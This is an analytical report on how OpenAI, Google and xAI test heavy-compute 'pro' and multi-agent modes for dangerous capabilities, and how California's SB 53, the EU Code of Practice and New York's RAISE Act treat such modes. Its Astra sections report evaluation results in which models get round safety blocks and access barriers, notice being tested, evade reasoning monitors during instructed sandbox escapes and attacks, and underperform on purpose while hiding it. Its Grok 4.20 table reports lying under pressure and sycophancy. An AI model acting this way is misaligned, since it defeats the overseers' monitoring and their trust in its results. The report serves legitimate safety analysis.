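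On a self-improvement test, Astra found and fixed 78% of 41 real bugs from OpenAI's research, up from 50.5% for GPT-5.5. OpenAI reported that this was still below its threshold for High. Another test, MLE-Bench Revised, ranks the model's ordinary solutions to 72 machine-learning problems against a range of good solutions, which OpenAI produces by running a system with additional inference compute. The result indicates how close an ordinary run comes to a heavy-compute one, but OpenAI uses the heavy-compute system only for comparison and the score is for the ordinary run.

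### Behaviour at high effort

OpenAI's older argument for using base results as proxies was strongest for behaviour. The Astra card adds evidence on this, with results from several alignment tests at maximum effort. In one test, after a second model blocked an action as unsafe, Sol tried to get round the block 5% of the time and Astra never did. In another, the barriers were softer, such as an "access denied" error, and Sol looked for a way round them 64% of the time, compared with 19% for Astra.

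High effort can also make such results less trustworthy, and may have done so for Astra. Apollo Research found that Astra mentioned being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at the "xhigh" setting and 50.6% at "max". A model that detects signs of a test may behave better than it would with a customer. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against its alignment.

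Longer reasoning mostly makes monitoring easier. Astra's chain of thought was less informative than Sol's, largely because it was shorter, and much of the difference disappeared when OpenAI compared long chains of equal length. In one test, OpenAI told Astra to escape a restricted environment secretly. Astra more easily evaded monitors that read only its reasoning at low effort than at higher effort, when it tended to mention the secret task.

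The exception was a test in which OpenAI told Astra to attack a planted target and mentioned that a monitor was reading its reasoning. Astra wrote much less reasoning in that test, and some successful attacks at the highest efforts contained no reasoning text. A monitor that could also see Astra's actions caught all of these attacks.

These experiments vary how long one agent thinks but not how many agents work together, which is what distinguishes Ultra. OpenAI acknowledged it had not measured how often agents working for the same user in Codex communicate with each other, although it had noticed them doing so internally.

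### Appendices for new products

After releasing the Astra card, OpenAI added an appendix on 22 September about GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, the smaller models in the family. On 29 September it added another about "dots", agents that run continuously on a user's behalf. In the change log, OpenAI describes dots as "built on existing model and agent capabilities" and powered by Astra.

OpenAI described o3-pro in much the same way but published no appendix for it. That could be justified, since an always-on agent can act when nobody is watching, which raises new questions about behaviour and permissions, while o3-pro only answered questions more carefully. OpenAI also published an addendum when it moved its browsing agent, Operator, to a version of o3. It seems more willing to document a product that can do new things on its own than one that does existing tasks better.

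But better answers could move a model across a capability threshold, so on that ground the case for an o3-pro appendix was at least as strong. The appendix could have been as short as Operator's five pages.

The change log has no entry for GPT-6.2 Astra or GPT-6.2 Sol, the newest pair. The September results come from different models and different settings, so they are at best a proxy for these two.

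### What a curve can replace

For a setting that only makes the model think for longer, a good curve can be more useful than a separate card. Suppose a score rises by 4 points each time the number of tokens doubles, and the last point on the curve is 6 points below a threshold. If the trend continued, the model would reach the threshold after one and a half more doublings, or at about 2.8 times as many tokens. A reader could then check whether any product on sale uses that many. A card with one score for the pro tier would not support that calculation, and it would be out of date as soon as OpenAI introduced a heavier setting.

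The calculation is least reliable beyond the last point on the curve, where it matters most. A curve may flatten because the test has no harder questions left, or rise suddenly once a model can complete a whole chain of steps. A model could also underperform deliberately. When OpenAI told Astra to do so on a test of hazardous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor reading its reasoning caught less than 11% of the deliberate errors. This is evidence that Astra can underperform when asked, but OpenAI did not find that it had done so unprompted.

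Parallel attempts need a separate measurement. In Irregular's tests of long attacks, Astra succeeded in 59% of attempts on average but solved 9 of 10 challenges at least once. A system that always picked a successful attempt when there was one would therefore score 90%, with no extra effort per attempt. OpenAI has already reported results in a suitable form for SRE-Bench, which tests whether a model can work out what a program does without its source code. It published results for one attempt and for four, and counted the tokens used in all four. Astra solved 99.2% of the challenges within four attempts, compared with 68.7% for Sol, and used about a quarter as many tokens. OpenAI could plot pro mode in the same way, scoring the final answer that a customer receives against all the tokens used to produce it.

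A capability curve also leaves out the safeguards around a product. For Astra, OpenAI monitors all customer use that involves tools, which should include Ultra's subagents when they run commands. It also tests resistance to repeated jailbreak attempts, and counts the model as successful only if every attempt fails. Those results show the effect of more attempts by the attacker, but a card for pro mode would also need to report what happens when the model itself makes more attempts.

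## How other developers and the law treat heavy-compute modes

Google and xAI also sell modes that run several lines of reasoning, or several agents, on one question. Google tested its version, Deep Think, for dangerous capabilities in August 2025 and again in February 2026. xAI published no such tests for Grok 4 Heavy or for the multi-agent mode of its later Grok 4.20.

### Gemini 2.5 Deep Think

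Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* is dated 1 August 2025, six days before OpenAI released GPT-5. Google had already tested and documented the ordinary model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it ran the full set of dangerous-capability tests again on Deep Think because of "exceptional differences" between the two. For example, Deep Think scored 34.8% on Humanity's Last Exam, compared with 21.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

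Google's equivalent of OpenAI's High threshold is a "critical capability level". It sets an alert threshold well below each one, so that a model should trigger a warning before it becomes dangerous. The technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) gives the ordinary model's results, which allows a comparison:

| Test | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think |
|---|---|---|
| Help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Below the alert threshold | Alert threshold reached |
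| Easy hacking challenges | 74 of 76 | 73 of 76 |
| Medium hacking challenges | 11 of 13 | 13 of 13 |
| Hard hacking challenges | 1 of 13 | 3 of 13 |
| Situational awareness (working out and using facts about its own deployment) | 2 of 11 | 3 of 11 |

Based on the weapons result, Google could not rule out that Deep Think had reached the critical level, so it launched the mode with additional safeguards, including monitoring of use and human review of flagged conversations. No other developer discussed here has come as close to reporting that a heavy-compute mode needed different safeguards from its base model.

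However, the extra compute may not have caused the change. Google had also given Deep Think further reinforcement learning and a collection of high-quality solutions to mathematics problems, so it differed from Gemini 2.5 Pro in more than compute. Google also tested Deep Think more thoroughly. Its internal weapons tests of Gemini 2.5 Pro used multiple-choice and open-ended questions. For Deep Think, it added 15 experts who worked through what an attacker with few resources would need, and their judgement was one of the main reasons for the alert. Gemini 2.5 Pro might have done better than its published result under the same tests.

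The hacking results changed less. Google counted a challenge as solved if at least one of 10 or 20 attempts succeeded, so Gemini 2.5 Pro already had much of the benefit of repeated attempts. Deep Think solved two more of the 13 hard challenges, which could be chance. On a separate test of hacking skills, the published scores for hard tasks fell from 6 of 12 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 4 of 12 for Deep Think, but Google had made some of the tasks harder before testing Deep Think. When Google ran both models on the revised test, Deep Think did better overall.

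Deep Think also behaved differently from its base model. On Google's automated test of text conversations, it broke the safety policies 16.3 percentage points less often and refused more harmless requests. If OpenAI's pro tiers have had no extra training, they probably differ less from their base models than Deep Think does from its own, but Google's results are a reason to run at least a small comparison.

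### Deep Think on Gemini 3 and 3.1

Later versions of Deep Think look more like OpenAI's pro tiers. Subscribers switched on the first Gemini 3 Deep Think from a menu after choosing Gemini 3 Pro. It scored 41.0% on Humanity's Last Exam, compared with 37.5% for Gemini 3 Pro, and Google attributed its high scores to parallel reasoning. Google said in *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3* that it was giving safety testers access before subscribers.

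Google's February 2026 announcement, *Gemini 3 Deep Think*, described a "major upgrade" to the mode. The accompanying document, Google DeepMind's *Model Evaluation*, describes benchmarks in subjects such as mathematics, physics and chemistry. Google DeepMind published the dangerous-capability results about a week later in its *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026), which says that Google ran a full evaluation "focusing on Deep Think mode".

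That card includes a rare comparison of the same model with and without its heavy-compute mode on dangerous tasks. In hacking, Deep Think did "considerably worse" than ordinary Gemini 3.1 Pro once Google accounted for the cost of inference, which matters for an attacker with a fixed budget. Google also found no sign that Deep Think was more capable even with a lot of inference, the relevant case for an attacker who can spend freely.

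This doesn't necessarily conflict with AISI's finding that larger token limits raise hacking scores, because the extra tokens are used differently. AISI let an agent work for longer, so it could run more commands and learn from the output. A mode that thinks more before each command may use up the same token budget in fewer steps. o3-pro's poor results in agentic coding fit this explanation, but outsiders can't check it because Google published neither the scores nor the budgets.

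The other results are harder to interpret. Gemini 3.1 Pro with Deep Think averaged 1.27 on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks where 1.0 corresponds to a human-written solution. Gemini 3 Pro had averaged 1.04. Google gave no score for Gemini 3.1 Pro without Deep Think, so the improvement could have come from the new model, the mode or both. In the weapons category, Google placed the new model below the alert threshold that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached six months earlier. Google did not explain the apparent reversal, but it had revised its safety framework in the meantime, so the threshold may have moved.

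Google tested mainly in Deep Think mode, so it could use the heavier setting's results as a proxy for the lighter one. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* similarly uses Gemini 3 Pro's results because Flash is the less capable model. OpenAI usually does the reverse, using the base model's results as a proxy for the stronger pro tier. Google's approach is safer when the heavier setting is stronger, but its hacking results show that this assumption needs checking. Testing only Deep Think would have led Google to underestimate what an attacker could get from ordinary Gemini 3.1 Pro for the same money.

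### Grok 4 Heavy and Grok 4.20

xAI launched Grok 4 and Grok 4 Heavy in July 2025. Heavy uses several agents on one problem, and Scientific American reported that it scored 44.4% on Humanity's Last Exam, compared with 38.6% for Grok 4 with tools. A week after the launch, Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, noted that xAI had published no system card for either. xAI said that it had tested the model internally.

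xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) is dated 20 August, about six weeks after the launch. It covers Grok 4 in xAI's API and in its consumer apps but never mentions Heavy. xAI did not say that the Grok 4 results should stand in for Heavy's, as OpenAI had done for o3-pro.

The card does not cover Heavy, but it shows how much a model's score can depend on the product around it. On questions about virology laboratory work, Grok 4 scored 60% through the API and 71% in the consumer version. xAI gave no reason for the difference, which is larger than any gain OpenAI reported for GPT-5.5 Pro in biology. Both versions scored far above the human expert baseline.

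xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), published in April, goes further. It describes a single-agent and a multi-agent mode and gives some results for both. In every row of this table with a percentage, a lower figure is better:

| Measure | Single agent | Multiple agents |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests answered | 0% | 0% |
| Harmful requests answered after a user's jailbreak | 1% | 2% |
| Answers changed by a misleading hint | 4% | 3% |
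| Answers that shifted with the user's stated beliefs | 35% | 38% |
| Gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy | 19% | 26% |
| Lies told under pressure | 27% | Not reported |
| Harmful agentic tasks carried out | 30% | Not reported |
| Biology, chemistry, hacking and manipulation | Tested | Not reported |

These figures give some support to OpenAI's view that a base model's behaviour is a good proxy for its pro tier, because refusals barely changed. But the multi-agent mode was worse at judging its own accuracy, which matters if customers take a heavy mode's confidence as a sign that it has checked the answer. xAI left out the test of lying because it requires replacing the system prompt, which would have interfered with each subagent's instructions.

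OpenAI retested GPT-5 Pro on biology and relied on base results for behaviour. xAI retested behaviour but relied on single-agent results for dangerous capabilities. xAI's choice is harder to defend, because results are most likely to differ on capabilities. xAI reasoned that Grok 4.20 did not substantially increase the risk from hacking because its 53% success rate on one public benchmark was no higher than those of the best existing models. That rate is weak evidence of what several agents could do together.

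### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, which requires developers to publish safety information about their most advanced models, took effect on 1 January 2026. The law was not yet in force when o1-pro, o3-pro, GPT-5 Pro, GPT-5.2 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think and Grok 4 Heavy launched. GPT-5.4 Pro was the first of OpenAI's pro tiers to launch after that date.

California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* requires a developer to publish a transparency report when it deploys "a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model". The report can be part of a system card. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results and the role of outside evaluators.

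The Act does not define "substantially modified" or mention inference compute. Whether a pro tier with unchanged weights needs its own report therefore depends on what counts as the model.

On the narrower reading, only further training modifies a model. The Act defines a frontier model by its training compute, with a threshold of 10^26 operations that includes fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and "other material modifications". It also defines deployment partly as making a model available for "combination with other software", which implies that the software around a model is separate from it. A program that runs o3 ten times and picks the best answer would then count as other software, even if OpenAI wrote it.

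The Act's definitions give some support to a broader reading. The Act defines an artificial intelligence model as an "engineered or machine-based system" that works out from its inputs how to generate outputs, and it describes weights as parameters "in a frontier model" that help determine those outputs. If the weights are only part of the model, a new way of generating and combining answers could modify the rest of it. A court could accept this argument, but the narrower reading fits the definition of a frontier model better.

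The Act leaves much of the decision to developers. A large developer must publish a safety framework describing how it determines when a model is "substantially modified enough to require disclosures", and it could state there whether a large increase in inference compute counts. It must then follow the framework, and California's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

xAI (2025) published a framework on 30 December that it said complied with the Act. It includes no description of when a model counts as substantially modified. Anthropic has proposed a federal rule under which developers would update their system cards after a substantial modification, but its summary of the proposal does not define the term either. Anthropic also keeps its legal compliance framework separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, which remains voluntary. Where a company makes a promise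 about testing can therefore affect whether California can enforce it.

The legal question also depends on when a pro tier launches. OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Pro on the same day as GPT-5.4 Thinking, which needed a report as a new model if its training passed the compute threshold. The dispute would then be over what that report had to contain. The Act requires a summary of the assessments a developer made under its own framework, so if the framework did not require a separate test of Pro, there would be nothing more to summarise. A tier released two months after its base model, as o3-pro was, would instead raise the question of whether it was a substantial modification of that model.

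Deep Think's February upgrade is different because it seems to have changed more than the compute. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro's "upgraded core intelligence" had debuted in Deep Think a week earlier. If that core was a new or substantially modified frontier model, Google would have had to publish a report when it released the Deep Think upgrade. The Gemini 3.1 Pro card would then have been a week late, unless Google had already published a report that met the requirements.

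The Act also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made reasonably and in good faith. A company that knew its pro tier was much more dangerous than the base model would risk violating the Act if it claimed that the base model's card covered both. If no report was due, it could still stay silent about the pro tier.

Official guidance is unlikely to settle the matter soon. The California Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" by 1 January 2027, but it does not have to review the term "substantially modified". The department could propose a definition of "frontier model" that takes account of inference compute, but the Legislature would have to adopt it.

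### The EU Code of Practice and New York's RAISE Act

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice addresses inference compute more directly. Signing the Code is voluntary, and companies that sign can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic signed the whole Code, while xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

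Under that chapter, developers must try to draw out a model's abilities at least as well as a realistic attacker could. Suggested methods include adjusting test-time compute and improving tools and scaffolding. Developers must also update the report they give the EU's AI Office if a material change undermines their case that the model's risks are acceptable. The chapter's examples of such a change include an increase in inference compute, so a company must consider whether an update is needed even if the weights are the same.

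The developer still has to judge whether the increase is material. A two-point gain on a biology score from a pro tier might not be, especially if the original tests accounted for heavy compute use. The full report goes to regulators, and the Code requires a public summary only where one is needed to assess or reduce the risks. A company could therefore meet its European obligations for a pro tier without publishing anything like a system card.

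New York's RAISE Act will do little to clarify whether running a model with more compute, but unchanged weights, makes it a substantially modified model. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 on the understanding that lawmakers would amend it to follow California's approach more closely, and a rule modelled on California's would leave the same doubt. The Act's main duties are due to begin on 1 January 2027, so it has not yet applied to any pro tier.
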